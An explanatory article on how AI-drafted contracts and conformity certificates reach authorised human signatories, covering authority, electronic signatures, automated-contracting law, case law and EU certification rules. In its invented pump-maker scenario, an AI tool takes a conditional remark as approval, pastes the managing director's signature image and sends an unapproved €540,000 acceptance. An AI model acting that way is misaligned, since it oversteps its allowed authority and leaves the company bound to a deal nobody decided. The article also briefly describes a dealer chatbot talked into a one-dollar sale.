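# Human approval of AI-drafted contracts and certificates: who may sign, how drafts reach them, and where sign-off fails

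## What makes a signature on a document count?

Organisations act in law through people, often by having them sign documents. A manager signs a purchase contract, and the company owes the price. An engineer signs a certificate, and a customer installs the product because of it. Contracts and certificates like these are consequential documents, meaning that they create an obligation or state a fact on which others are entitled to rely. A draft with the same words has neither effect until someone signs or publishes it.

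Generative AI, software that writes text in response to instructions, now produces many draft contracts and certificates. The signatory, the person who signs for an organisation with the authority to do so, still has the power to commit that organisation.

A hypothetical water pump manufacturer needs a supply contract to buy electric motors for €180,000 a year over three years. It also needs a declaration of conformity to sell a new pump in the European Union. This declaration is the manufacturer's signed statement that the product meets the legal requirements that apply to it. An AI tool can write a plausible version of either document in seconds, but several things still have to happen before either one counts.

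### Drafting, reviewing, approving and signing

Drafting is producing the text. Reviewing is checking it against a reference, such as the company's standard terms or a test report, and noting what is wrong. Approval is a recorded decision that one exact version of a document may proceed. Signing commits the organisation to that version.

In a workshop of five people, the owner may do all four acts in an afternoon without much harm. Larger companies split them among several people, and each act can then go wrong separately. A reviewer may find an error but have no power to stop the document. A finance director may approve the fourth version while the fifth goes out for signature. A managing director may sign without reading, assuming that everyone else has read the document.

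Software tends to treat these acts as one, and the industry's terms add to the confusion. Workday's *Agentic Contract Review and Redlining Is Here* describes an AI agent that edits a contract and explains each edit, so that a person can "approve changes" before they go to the other side. Approving a change here means accepting an edit, which is part of reviewing. It doesn't show whether anyone has decided that the company should enter into the contract.

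The law firm Lewis Silkin's notes on contract automation treat document generation, approvals, negotiation, and execution (signing) with storage as separate stages. The list is a scale of what a company might automate, not a timetable. A company that followed it in order would approve a text and then negotiate changes to it. An approval covers one exact version, so a change to the liability clause on the last day needs a new approval.

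### Actual and apparent authority

A person has actual authority when an organisation has given them the power to bind it. For example, a pump maker's purchasing manager has actual authority to sign purchases worth up to €100,000 if the board has told her that she may.

Someone has apparent authority to bind an organisation when an outsider can reasonably infer that power from how the organisation presents them, regardless of its internal rules. For example, the pump maker gives the same manager the title "Head of Purchasing" and has honoured every order she has signed with the motor supplier, which does not know about the €100,000 limit.

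Her actual and apparent authority usually match, but they would differ if she signed the motor contract, which commits the company to €540,000 over its life. That is far beyond her actual authority, yet the supplier may well be able to hold the company to the deal. For that to happen, the company's own conduct must have created the impression that she had authority, so a stranger who merely claims to be Head of Purchasing binds no one. The supplier's inference must also be reasonable, which it would not be if the supplier had seen her limit in writing. Legal systems differ in the details, and contracts that software concludes with no person involved raise further questions.

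A signing limit is an instruction to staff. The company can discipline a manager who exceeds it, but may still be bound by the contract if the supplier dealt with her in good faith. The company therefore has to stop an over-limit contract before it is sent to the supplier.

If the managing director approves the motor contract and tells the purchasing manager to sign it, the purchasing manager has actual authority for that one document, but her ordinary limit doesn't change.

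### What electronic signatures and seals prove

According to Melento's *Designing Legally-Sound Contract Lifecycle Automation (CLM + AI)* (2026), an article by a seller of contract software, US law does not require any particular technology for electronic signatures, and a signature generally holds if it reflects an intent to be bound and can be attributed to the signer. A name typed at the end of an email can be enough. The European Union's eIDAS Regulation of 2014 distinguishes simple, advanced and qualified signatures, and only a qualified signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one in every member state.

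Behind the advanced and qualified tiers there is usually some cryptography:

1. Software computes a document digest, a short code that depends on the document's exact content and changes when the content changes.
2. The signatory's secret key, which only she should be able to use, turns the digest into a signature.
3. The recipient's software computes the digest afresh and checks it against the signature with a matching public key. If someone has moved a decimal point in the meantime, the check fails.
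4. An electronic credential ties the public key to a named person. For a qualified signature, a supervised provider has to verify her identity before it issues that credential.

A successful check is good evidence of who signed and that the text is unchanged. Simple signatures can be much weaker evidence of identity. If the signatory clicks a link in an email, the record may show little more than that a person or program had access to her inbox.

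An electronic seal is an organisation's counterpart to a personal signature. It can use the same mathematics, but its credential names the organisation instead of an individual. Under eIDAS, a seal serves as evidence that a document came from that organisation and that nobody has altered it since. A server can apply seals automatically, for example to ten thousand invoices overnight, so a seal is poor evidence that a person made a decision about any particular document.

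Neither device establishes authority. The credential may name the purchasing manager and perhaps her employer, but it will not normally include her €100,000 limit. If she holds a qualified signature in her own name and leaves the pump maker in March, she can still produce a valid signature in April, because the credential confirms her identity, which has not changed. Melento's article lists the validation of signatories "with authority to bind the organisation" as a separate requirement from authenticating them.

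A signature also does not show that anyone read the text. Signing software processes the file and cannot detect whether the signatory paid attention to it. Courts in many countries generally hold people to terms they signed without reading. This rule helps whoever receives the document, but it gives the signatory's own organisation no assurance about the contents.

### What the drafting tools do

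The tools on sale in 2026 work at several points along this path. The simplest fill in templates. Lewis Silkin describes intake forms in which a business user picks options from menus and the software inserts the matching data and clauses, and says that Google Docs or Microsoft Forms can be enough to start with.

Other tools propose wording. In the example in Wolters Kluwer's *AI-assisted drafting* (2026), the other side sends back a contract with changes. The assistant flags a departure from the company's standard position and offers three fallback clauses the company has already approved. The lawyer picks one, which Wolters Kluwer calls a shift "from drafter to editor".

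Software can now redline a whole contract, marking proposed changes throughout, rather than a single clause. Workday's agent compares the contract with a company's playbook, its written list of preferred and acceptable terms, and tries to make the smallest edits that would bring the text into line. Software can also route the finished document for approval, start the signing process and file the result. These descriptions come mostly from the sellers, so they are better evidence of what the tools are for than of how well they work.

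Everlaw's *In-House Innovation Report* (2026), based on a survey of 300 in-house legal professionals in the United States conducted with Wakefield Research, found that 86% use generative AI for legal work, up from 52% in 2025 and 23% in 2024. Everlaw sells legal software and took the earlier figures from "similar" surveys, so the growth rate is approximate. But the 86% looks about right, since Law360 Pulse's *What In-House Candidates Want To Know About Cos.' AI Plans* reports 85% of legal departments from a separate survey by the Association of Corporate Counsel.

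Those figures cover all legal work, and the figures for contracts alone are lower and less reliable. Lewis Silkin says 58% of in-house lawyers use AI to help draft contracts, but doesn't name a survey. Artificial Lawyer's *Inhouse Contract AI Use Accelerating* (2026) reports a poll of 452 in-house professionals by LegalOn, another vendor, in which 52% of teams were using or evaluating AI for contract review. According to a survey release in Construction SuperConference's *AI Adoption Doubles in Corporate Legal Departments*, 83% of respondents were using or trying generative AI for summaries, 63% for identifying contract clauses and 37% for first-pass review. People seem more willing to use AI to understand a document than to judge it.

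Many legal departments also lack the organized systems that the vendors describe. A survey by the contracting association WorldCC and the software company Sirion, covered in Artificial Lawyer's *Inhouse AI?* (2026), found that contracts were scattered across separate systems and that there was usually no digital playbook. Axiom's *Legal AI is Everywhere* (2026), based on 528 in-house legal leaders, found that two-thirds of legal teams use general-purpose AI in its default configuration. A chatbot set up this way doesn't have the company's signing limits unless someone types them in, and staff can copy and paste its output to a signatory outside any approval system.

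Outside lawyers may also be reviewing fewer drafts. In *New Research*, Pasternak (2026) reports for Everlaw that 54% of respondents had already reduced the work they send to law firms because of AI. Everlaw's chief legal officer expects the decline to fall mostly on the lowest-value tasks, which could mean that one fewer person reads a routine supply contract before it is signed.

Legal professionals are divided on whether AI should give final approval to contracts. In a Paragon Legal study, covered in ABA Journal's *Nearly half of in-house legal professionals report internal conflict because of AI*, 45% said this was not an acceptable use of AI. Responsibility for mistakes is also unsettled. In Ironclad's *2026 State of AI Report* (2026), a vendor's survey of 822 in-house and law-firm professionals, 49% had robust policies for errors, and 96% said they would use AI more if accountability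 for errors were clearly defined.

### Promises and statements of fact

A company promises to do something in a contract and states that something is true in a certificate, so the reviewer has a different job with each. This holds even though both documents end in a signature and drafting software may treat them as templates in the same folder.

A contract reviewer mainly checks whether the company wants the terms and can perform them. A playbook helps because much of the answer is in the text. The supplier also reads the same draft with its own interests in mind, and may catch a wrong price if the error hurts it. If both sides later regret a clause, they can agree to change it.

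A certificate has to be true, and the signer cannot confirm that by rereading it. A declaration of conformity can be complete and well formatted but still false. The evidence is in the test reports, the design files and ultimately the pump itself. No counterparty negotiates the wording, and the people who rely on it, such as customers and market inspectors, typically see it only after publication. If the statement was false when the engineer signed it, the company cannot make it true by agreement with anyone.

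Contracts and certificates overlap somewhat, because contracts often contain statements of fact, such as that a supplier holds a particular safety certification. A reviewer has to check these statements the same way they would check a certificate.

### Two documents from request to signature

The motor contract starts when the production planner at the fictional pump maker asks for a new source of motors. Before drafting begins, somebody has to decide that the company will buy them, and from whom. The AI tool then fills the company's template with the supplier's name, the price and the three-year term, and a person can be required to confirm each against the agreed offer. The supplier returns the draft with a lower cap on its liability for defective motors. The tool proposes a fallback clause, and a lawyer decides whether to accept it or hold out.

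Once the wording is stable, the finance director decides whether to approve that version for the full €540,000. If the director approves, the contract goes to the managing director, because it exceeds the purchasing manager's limit. Before signing, the managing director can compare the digest of the file on the screen with that of the approved version, but must still decide whether to commit the company. If the signing link were sent to the purchasing manager by mistake, it would still work.

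The declaration of conformity begins with a request from the sales team, which wants to ship a new pump. The AI tool can copy the model number and the manufacturer's address from company records. It can also suggest which EU laws and technical standards apply, but an engineer should decide, because if a law is left off the list, a required test may be missed. A reviewer then compares every statement in the draft with the test reports. The head of quality approves that version, and someone the company has authorized to do so signs it. The law requires a named person to sign some certificates but not others. Releasing the pump for sale with its declaration is a separate decision, which the company can also reserve for a person.

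Suppose the laboratory tested the pump with the old motor. Once production switches to the new motor, the declaration may be untrue of the pumps that leave the factory, even if the supply contract is exactly what the company wants and every field in the declaration matches the test report. Comparing the contract with a playbook or the declaration with its template would not reveal this. Somebody who knows about both documents has to ask whether the change of motor requires a new test.

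## Who is bound when an AI system commits a company without approval?

A company that skips its own approval step usually can't use the lapse to escape a contract. A supplier can't see whether anyone approved the document, and if buyers could cite a missed approval whenever they regretted a deal, suppliers would have to check their customers' internal approvals before delivering.

For employees, the doctrine of apparent authority produces this result. That doctrine developed around people, so it fits AI tools awkwardly. Lawmakers have mostly treated the tool as an instrument, like a fax machine, so its messages count as those of whoever uses it.

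A company can be worse off when an AI tool commits it without approval than when an employee exceeds her authority. If a purchasing manager goes over her limit, the supplier has to show that the company made her appear authorized, but if a tool sends the acceptance, the supplier may only have to show that the tool was the company's.

### Whose act is an automated message?

The fullest version of the instrument approach is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in July 2024 for states to copy into their own legislation. It covers computer systems that can act without a person necessarily reviewing the action or intervening. That probably includes an AI tool that can send email, even if the company meant someone to check every message, but not one that can only save drafts to a folder.

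Under Article 5 of the Model Law, a contract is not invalid solely because no person reviewed the steps that formed it. It can still be invalid on other grounds, and UNCITRAL's guide to the Model Law (2025) gives the example of a contract that itself requires human involvement. If the pump maker and the motor supplier have already agreed that only a person's signature counts, an email from a tool doesn't override that agreement.

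Article 7 then determines whose act the message is:

1. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing automated actions, that procedure applies. It might be in a framework contract between them or in the rules of a trading platform they both use.
2. If they haven't, the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose.
3. An unexpected outcome is not enough, by itself, to prevent attribution.
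4. Attribution does not settle the legal consequences, which depend on other law.

The fallback rule in paragraph 2 will govern most cases between companies that have never discussed the subject. To identify the user, UNCITRAL suggests considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and the action, who stood to benefit, the nature of the contract, and trade practice. The user doesn't need to have known about the particular message. If the pump maker rents its drafting tool from a software company, the acceptance is still almost certainly the pump maker's, because it connected the tool to its mailbox and would have received the motors. The pump maker may have a claim against the software company, but the Model Law does not cover such claims.

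Attribution under Article 7 only links a system's output to a person instead of to the machine. It doesn't establish that the message came from the pump maker's system, so a forged email raises a separate question of proof. It also leaves the law of agency in place, since the person using the tool may be acting for someone else. A company that loses on attribution can still argue that the contract fails for another reason, such as mistake.

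### When the other side should have known

Article 8 gives the user a limited way out. The other party may not rely on an automated action if two conditions both hold:

- the user could not reasonably have expected the action; and
- the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it.

Suppose the pump maker and the supplier have spent a month discussing 400 motors a year at €450 each, which comes to the €180,000. The AI tool then accepts 4,000 a year. The pump maker could argue that nothing in the negotiations made such an order foreseeable, and the supplier would find it hard to claim that it noticed nothing odd, because it took part in the same negotiations. Article 8 could then stop the supplier from asserting the larger quantity, or even that a contract exists.

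The argument would be much weaker if the tool had accepted the correct quantity two days before the managing director was due to decide. The supplier would have received exactly the acceptance it had hoped for, and Article 8 would help the pump maker only if the supplier had some reason to know that nobody there had approved it.

The condition about the user's own expectations may also become harder to satisfy. The test is objective, so the pump maker's actual surprise doesn't matter, and a supplier could argue that any business using generative AI in 2026 knows that it makes errors. The better answer is probably that the test concerns the particular action, and that a general awareness of errors doesn't make a tenfold order foreseeable. The guide does not settle this. It treats information about how a system works as relevant, while noting that a user may not have understood it, and it leaves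 the burden of proof to national law.

UNCITRAL put the whole of Article 8 in square brackets to mark it as optional, so a state can enact the attribution rules without it. Delegates had disagreed about whether they needed it. Some thought existing contract law could deal with unexpected outputs and feared that a special rule would disturb national doctrines of mistake. Others thought it would be useful in countries where those doctrines leave gaps. The rule also departs from UNCITRAL's usual policy of applying the same substantive law to a contract whatever technology the parties used to make it.

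### Has any country adopted the Model Law?

No country is known to have enacted the Model Law by early October 2026. UNCITRAL's (2026) overview of treaties and model laws, dated 1 September, has no column for it and so cannot rule out an enactment. For now, the Model Law is mainly useful as a statement of what many governments could agree on and as a source of wording.

Some of its content is entering national law through an older text, a UN convention of 2005. *The Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026*, passed by the Parliament of Mauritius in May 2026, closely follows the convention's wording in providing that a contract formed by automated systems is not invalid merely because no person reviewed each action or the resulting contract. The Act also lets a person withdraw a typing error made while dealing with someone else's system, if that system offered no chance to correct it.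 It has no counterpart to Article 7 or Article 8, and it takes effect only on dates the government has yet to proclaim.

In a May 2026 note, UNCITRAL (2026) set out a plan to merge the Model Law with five earlier texts on electronic commerce, so it may eventually reach legislatures as part of a larger package. Kern argues in *From Code to Consent* that the earlier texts do not adequately address AI's autonomy, a gap the Model Law is supposed to fill.

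### The American rules

In the United States, similar rules have been in force for much longer. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts statutes for states to adopt, completed the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) in 1999, and every state except New York has enacted it. New York has its own statute on electronic signatures.

Section 14 is the closest match to Article 5. It allows a contract to be formed between two "electronic agents", or between one and an individual. Two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or reviewed the resulting terms. The term is misleading because the Act uses it for a program that acts without review by an individual, not for an agent in the legal sense. The drafters' official comments treat the program as a tool and hold whoever uses it responsible for the results.

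Section 9 covers attribution more loosely than Article 7. An electronic record or signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. The other side can prove this in any manner, including by showing that a security procedure worked. The effect of the record or signature then depends on the context and any agreement between the parties. A supplier relying on section 9 would produce the email headers, the server logs and perhaps evidence that the pump maker's tool had sent earlier orders from the same address.

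Section 10 covers changes and errors in transmission, but it offers little help to a company whose own tool made the error. One rule protects a party that followed an agreed security procedure when the other side did not, provided the procedure would have caught the error. Another protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with a company's program and gets no chance to correct it, as when a customer types 11 instead of 1. Neither rule covers a company whose program sent the wrong message exactly as composed. That company must rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which section 10 preserves.

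Under both UETA and the Model Law, a contract can exist without human review. UETA has no equivalent to the Model Law's Article 8, which covers unexpected actions by automated systems.

### What have courts decided?

The leading appellate decision on contracts between programs is *Quoine v B2C2* (Singapore Court of Appeal, 2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and its own software placed orders there to keep the market supplied. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update that software, which lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders. The platform then began closing the positions of customers who had traded on borrowed money, buying the cryptocurrency ether for them at whatever price was available.

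When B2C2's trading program had too little market data, it fell back on an asking price of about 10 bitcoin for one ether. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin, so the software on Quoine's platform paid roughly 250 times the market price. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades. B2C2 sued, citing terms that made completed orders irreversible.

Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had acted under a mistake that B2C2 knew about or should have known about. Since no person had known about the trades when they happened, the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority considered what the programmer of B2C2's software knew or believed from the time he wrote it until the trades took place. He had set the fallback price to protect B2C2 in a thin market, not because he believed that only a mistaken buyer would ever pay it. The majority also held that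 the buyers had been wrong about how the platform would behave, not about the terms of the trades, and the law of mistake generally covers only mistakes about terms. Four of the five judges held Quoine liable for breach of contract.

Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered the error obvious. Under that approach, B2C2 could not have kept a windfall merely because its software made the trades overnight.

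*Quoine* is weaker authority for generative AI than for deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. The programs in the case were deterministic, and the majority framed its test for programs of that kind. A court can sensibly ask what a programmer had in mind when he wrote a fallback price into the code, but the question makes much less sense for a language model, whose developers work at another company and know nothing about the motor contract. A court might look instead to the employee who configured the tool or wrote its instructions, but *Quoine* does not settle whether it should.

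*Moffatt v Air Canada* is more famous and has even less to do with contract formation. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the ordinary price and claim the discount within 90 days. It also linked to another page on the website that ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him.

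In 2024 the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected the airline's argument, which it said amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. It held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. The tribunal awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly making an untrue statement to someone who reasonably relies on it and loses money as a result.

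The tribunal did not find that the chatbot had made a contract, so the case gives little support to the view that a company must keep every promise its AI system makes. It is also a small-claims decision that binds no other court. Its reasoning applies more directly to statements of fact, such as a wrong pressure rating that the pump maker's website assistant gives a customer.

Later decisions have not filled the gap. In *Mobley v Workday*, for example, a federal court in California allowed a claim to proceed in July 2024 that a software vendor had acted as an agent of the employers who used its tools to screen job applicants. But the claim concerned discrimination law, and the alleged agent was the vendor, not its software. No higher court appears to have ruled on whether a company must honor a contract that a generative AI system made without approval.

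### Should a malfunction be a defense?

The first argument for holding the user to its tool's messages is that the user controls the tool. The pump maker chose the tool, decided whether it could send email, and could have required a person to send the acceptance. The supplier could do none of this and saw only an ordinary acceptance. If a malfunction could void the deal, the supplier would need access to the pump maker's logs to find out whether it had a contract. The pump maker would also have an incentive to look for malfunctions only in contracts that had turned out badly.

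Older cases support this view. In 1972 a US federal appeals court held the insurer State Farm to a lapsed motor policy that its computer had reinstated, although the company called this an error. The judges reasoned that a computer works from the information and directions people give it.

People who favor a defense reply that this reasoning fits language models badly. Nobody directed the tool to order 4,000 motors, and its user may have had no practical way to predict that it would. They can also point to an example of manipulation from December 2023, when a visitor to a California Chevrolet dealer's website got its chatbot to agree to sell him a large SUV for one dollar and to call the offer legally binding. No sale followed and no court ruled on it, but a rule that bound the dealer would reward anyone who could talk a chatbot into a bad bargain.

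The strict side's best answer to the one-dollar car is that ordinary contract law can already deal with it, so a company doesn't need a special defense for AI when the other side was never misled. In 2005 the Singapore Court of Appeal refused to enforce orders for laser printers that a website had listed at S$66 instead of S$3,854, because the buyers knew the price was a mistake.

That answer is persuasive for absurd prices but less so for subtler errors, because the law of mistake generally requires a person who held a false belief about the terms. When a tool drafts and sends an acceptance by itself, perhaps nobody at the company held any belief about it. *Quoine* shows how far judges may then have to look to find a person whose beliefs matter. Article 8 avoids this search by making the outcome depend on what the user could have expected and what the other party should have realized.

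Under Article 8, the user bears the risk of its system's output unless the other party had reason to suspect something. The two camps disagree mainly about a supplier that had no such reason. The strict view seems stronger in that case, because someone has to bear the loss and the pump maker could have prevented it with a setting.

### Agreeing in advance who bears the risk

Companies that deal with each other regularly can decide by contract who is bound, without waiting for legislatures or courts. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, offer clauses that two businesses can put in a framework contract or a platform can include in its rules. They are preparing the terms for the European Law Institute (ELI), an association of lawyers that proposes legal reforms, in collaboration with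 UNCITRAL. The version of 28 May 2026 is a working draft that the institute's governing bodies have not approved, so the wording may change.

Under the draft's default, as under Article 7, each party bears the legal effects of what its own system does. The parties can choose among four ways to handle an "unexpected outcome". In the table, the pump maker and the supplier already have a framework contract, and the tool's unapproved acceptance meets the test for an unexpected outcome.

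| Option | Rule in the draft | Result for the pump maker |
|---|---|---|
| A | The user does not bear the effects of an unexpected outcome | It is free of the contract and owes no notice |
| B | The user can object promptly, and both parties then review the action | It probably needs the supplier's agreement to get out |
| C | The user is free but must give prompt notice, or can choose to accept the action | It can reject the deal or keep it |
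| D | The user is free only if it gives prompt notice | It is bound if it notices too late |

Option C looks generous to the user. The pump maker can reject the contract if motor prices fall in the days after the email, and keep it if they rise. Having to give prompt notice limits this advantage but doesn't remove it. A well-advised supplier would probably prefer option B or D.

The outcome depends largely on which of the draft's three definitions of "unexpected" the parties choose. An action can be unexpected if it falls outside the limits written in the contract, if the parties could not reasonably have expected it, or if it departs from the settings the user chose in accordance with the contract. If the contract limits automated purchases to €100,000, a €540,000 acceptance is unexpected under the first definition, whatever the supplier thought at the time. An internal signing limit normally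 has no effect on outsiders, but this one would work against the supplier because the supplier agreed to it.

Another clause in the draft requires each party to make its tool's settings match the limits in the contract. A pump maker that forgot to do so might not be bound by the purchase but might still owe damages for breaching this clause.

Some clauses instead reduce a company's protection. In one, the parties promise not to challenge a contract solely because no authorized person supervised the system. A company that signs it gives up the argument that nobody approved the deal, and keeps only whatever protection it has negotiated for unexpected outcomes. The draft also lets the parties restrict which AI systems each may use. Under one option, a party that uses a system outside the agreed list is responsible for all its effects, compensates the other side for any losses, and may lose the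 right to plead an unexpected outcome. An employee who pasted supplier emails into a personal chatbot could trigger that clause without knowing it existed.

### The acceptance that nobody approved

At the invented pump maker, the motor supplier sends a final offer on Monday and keeps it open until Friday. The AI tool handles correspondence from the purchasing department's mailbox. On Wednesday the finance director writes in an internal thread, "Fine by me if the managing director agrees." The tool treats this as approval. It fills in the acceptance, copies the managing director's signature image from an old contract and emails the document to the supplier, committing the company to €540,000 over three years. The managing director finds out the following Tuesday.

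On these facts, the pump maker would probably lose in most legal systems. The supplier made a definite offer, and a matching acceptance arrived in time from the pump maker's real mailbox. Under the Model Law, the message would be the pump maker's act because the pump maker was using the tool for its purchasing. Article 8 would be unlikely to help. The pump maker gave the tool a mailbox and access to old signatures, so it would struggle to argue that it could not have expected such an email. The supplier also had no reason to be suspicious.

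There is a good argument that the signature image is not a valid signature, because the managing director did not intend to sign. That may not matter, since many countries do not require a signature for a sale of goods. If the two companies are in different countries that have joined the UN convention on international sales, their contract usually needs no particular form. In most US states, however, a sale of goods for $500 or more generally needs a signed record, and the lawyers would argue over whether a signature pasted in by software counts as the company's.

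Small changes in the facts could reverse the result. If the supplier's offer had stated that neither side would be bound until both had signed a formal agreement, the pump maker would not be bound without a genuine signature, and it could deny that it ever gave one. If the purchasing manager had told the supplier on Tuesday that the managing director would decide the following week, the supplier should have phoned to check when an acceptance arrived on Wednesday evening, and could hardly claim that it reasonably took the email for the company's decision. If the tool had changed the delivery terms, the email might be a counteroffer, which would bind nobody until the supplier accepted it.

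The parties' history also matters. A supplier that has filled twenty orders from the same mailbox has good reason to trust the twenty-first, though less so if the earlier ones were for €2,000 each. This is a first contract with a new supplier, so there is no such history and probably no framework contract.

The company's actions on Tuesday may determine whether it is bound. If it writes to the supplier at once, explains the error and asks to withdraw, it preserves whatever defenses it has. The supplier may also agree, especially if it hasn't yet bought copper for the windings. If the managing director decides to think it over and the warehouse accepts the first delivery in the meantime, a court could treat the company as having adopted the contract, regardless of whether a person or an AI system sent the email.

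## Which certificates need a named human signatory?

An email from a software tool can be enough to form a contract, but the rules for many certificates require a particular kind of person to sign or decide. A manufacturer can choose almost anyone to sign its EU declaration of conformity, but only someone with the education and experience set by law can release a batch of medicine. Releasing a repaired aircraft part requires a specific authorisation. An independent certification body must assign a person to make its decision, although that person doesn't have to sign the certificate.

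These rules hardly mention AI-drafted paperwork. The closest they come is a proposed annex to the EU's rules on manufacturing medicines, which was still a draft in early November 2026. Most claims about what an AI tool may prepare are therefore inferences from rules about people.

### The manufacturer's own declaration

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has one of the newest versions of the declaration of conformity. The declaration requirement applies to providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market. A pump maker that only uses AI to write its paperwork isn't a provider, but the Act's wording is still relevant to it because EU product laws share a common model for these declarations.

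The duty covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 47*, an official page with the text of that article, sets out what the provider must do:

- draw up a written declaration for each system, with a physical or electronic signature, and keep it available to authorities for 10 years after the system goes on the market;
- state in it that the system meets the Act's requirements, which cover matters such as risk management and human oversight;
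- use a single declaration for all the EU laws that require one for that system; and
- keep the declaration up to date.

The provider assumes responsibility for compliance by drawing up the declaration, so it would probably gain little by showing later that an AI tool wrote the text or that the signature was defective.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex V* lists eight items that the declaration must contain. Most identify the system, the provider, the standards used and any outside body that assessed the system. Item 3 is a statement that the provider issues the declaration under its sole responsibility. Item 8 requires the place and date, a signature, the signer's name and function, and the party for whom that person signed.

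The sole responsibility in item 3 belongs to the company, not to the engineer who signs. If an authority finds the declaration false, the provider can't escape responsibility by blaming a test laboratory or software vendor, though it may be able to sue them. A provider that breaches its duties under Article 47 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Smaller companies face the lower of the two. National law determines whether the signatory is also personally liable, and the risk is greatest for someone who knew the statement was false.

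Neither Article 47 nor Annex V requires the signatory to have any qualification. The head of quality can sign, and so can a sales assistant if the company has authorised her. The "person" who signs is most naturally read as a human, though the text doesn't say so outright. The person needs a function within an organisation, and EU law doesn't treat an AI system as a person. An electronic seal alone would probably not be enough, since it names only the company.

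The Danish Energy Agency's *EU Declaration of Conformity (DoC)*, a blank template for ordinary product paperwork, has the same layout, with spaces for the product, the applicable laws and the standards, ending with the signatory's name, function and signature. An AI tool could fill in most of it, though a company may want the tool to leave some spaces blank.

### When do the AI Act's duties start?

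In July 2026 the EU postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is part of certain regulated products or is itself such a product. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

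The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 47 is in a later section, so artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 47* gives the original date of 2 August 2026. This probably makes no practical difference. The declaration has to state that the system meets the requirements of Section 2, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Section 1. An authority could hardly demand a declaration of compliance with requirements that don't apply yet.

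Article 47 of the AI Act won't govern the hypothetical pump maker's declaration, even if the pump has an AI controller, because the July regulation moved machinery to a list of products exempt from most of the Act. The European Union will instead add AI requirements to its Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

The pump's own paperwork changes sooner. The German accident insurers' association (DGUV) says on its page *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* that manufacturers must apply the old Machinery Directive until 19 January 2027 and the Machinery Regulation from the next day, with no period when they can choose between them. PECM's *Why you need to update your machinery CE marking paperwork* explains that the declaration must then cite the new regulation and include the sentence about the manufacturer's sole responsibility. If an AI tool copies the 2026 declaration for a pump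 sold in February 2027, the new declaration will cite the wrong law, even though it looks right.

Outsiders may soon find such mistakes more easily. Digital Policy Alert's *Council presidency and European Parliament reached provisional agreement on digital-by-default regulation* (2026) reports a deal reached on 9 June 2026 to amend 20 EU product laws. A text from the Council of the EU would have manufacturers make the declaration available through a web address or a scannable code, free and without a login.

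### A certificate from an independent body

European Accreditation, the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, cites an official definition of conformity assessment: a demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled. The assessment can lead to a manufacturer's declaration or an independent certificate. Customers have reason to want an outsider's opinion because the manufacturer profits if they believe its declaration. But the outsider is under pressure too, because the manufacturer usually pays the outsider's fee.

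ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for bodies that certify products, divides the work into stages. iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 17065:2012* lists these stages, which run from the application through evaluation, review and decision to the certificate and later surveillance. Evaluation includes testing and inspection. A reviewer then considers whether the results support certification, and someone decides whether to grant it.

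Clause 7.6.2, which European Accreditation quotes, requires the certification body to assign at least one person to make the decision. The person or committee that decides must not have taken part in the evaluation. An engineer who tested a pump therefore can't decide whether to certify it, because she would be judging her own work. The people who do the review may also make the decision.

A certifier may be related to a company that makes the certified product or advises on it. A clause reproduced in a checklist from IAS (2021), an accreditation body, bars the certifier's managers, reviewers and decision-makers from involvement in that company's activities.

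The standard doesn't require a professional licence. The certification body sets its own criteria for competence, and accreditors check whether it follows them. The standard is stricter about who makes the decision than about how the certificate shows it. The certificate must carry a signature "or other defined authorization" from the person responsible, so a printed name can be enough if the body has that person's agreement on record.

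The certification body is responsible for its decisions and must have insurance or reserves to cover its liabilities. A customer who relied on a wrong certificate may still struggle to recover money from it. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice considered a German patient's claim against TÜV Rheinland, the German body that had assessed the quality system of the French company that made her defective breast implants. The court held that such a body has no general duty to make surprise inspections or examine products, but must act on evidence that a product may not comply with the requirements. It left the conditions for liability to national law.

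A third party's certificate doesn't relieve the manufacturer of responsibility. Under Annex V of the AI Act, a declaration names the outside body and its certificate where there is one, but the provider still takes sole responsibility. Many products don't need an outside assessment. The Machinery Regulation lists categories with special procedures, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. An ordinary water pump probably isn't on that list, so the invented company's pump might go on sale without any outsider examining it.

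### Releasing a batch of medicine

In the EU, a batch of medicine can't go on sale until a Qualified Person has certified that the manufacturer made and checked it in line with the law and the medicine's marketing authorisation, the licence under which it is sold. Each batch needs its own certification, whereas one declaration of conformity can cover a pump model for years.

Under Directive 2001/83/EC, a Qualified Person for human medicines normally needs a degree from at least four years of study in pharmacy, chemistry, biology or a related subject, and two years' practical experience with authorised manufacturers. The manufacturer must have at least one such person permanently available. It can't give the Qualified Person's task to an employee without these qualifications, though it could let that employee sign a declaration of conformity.

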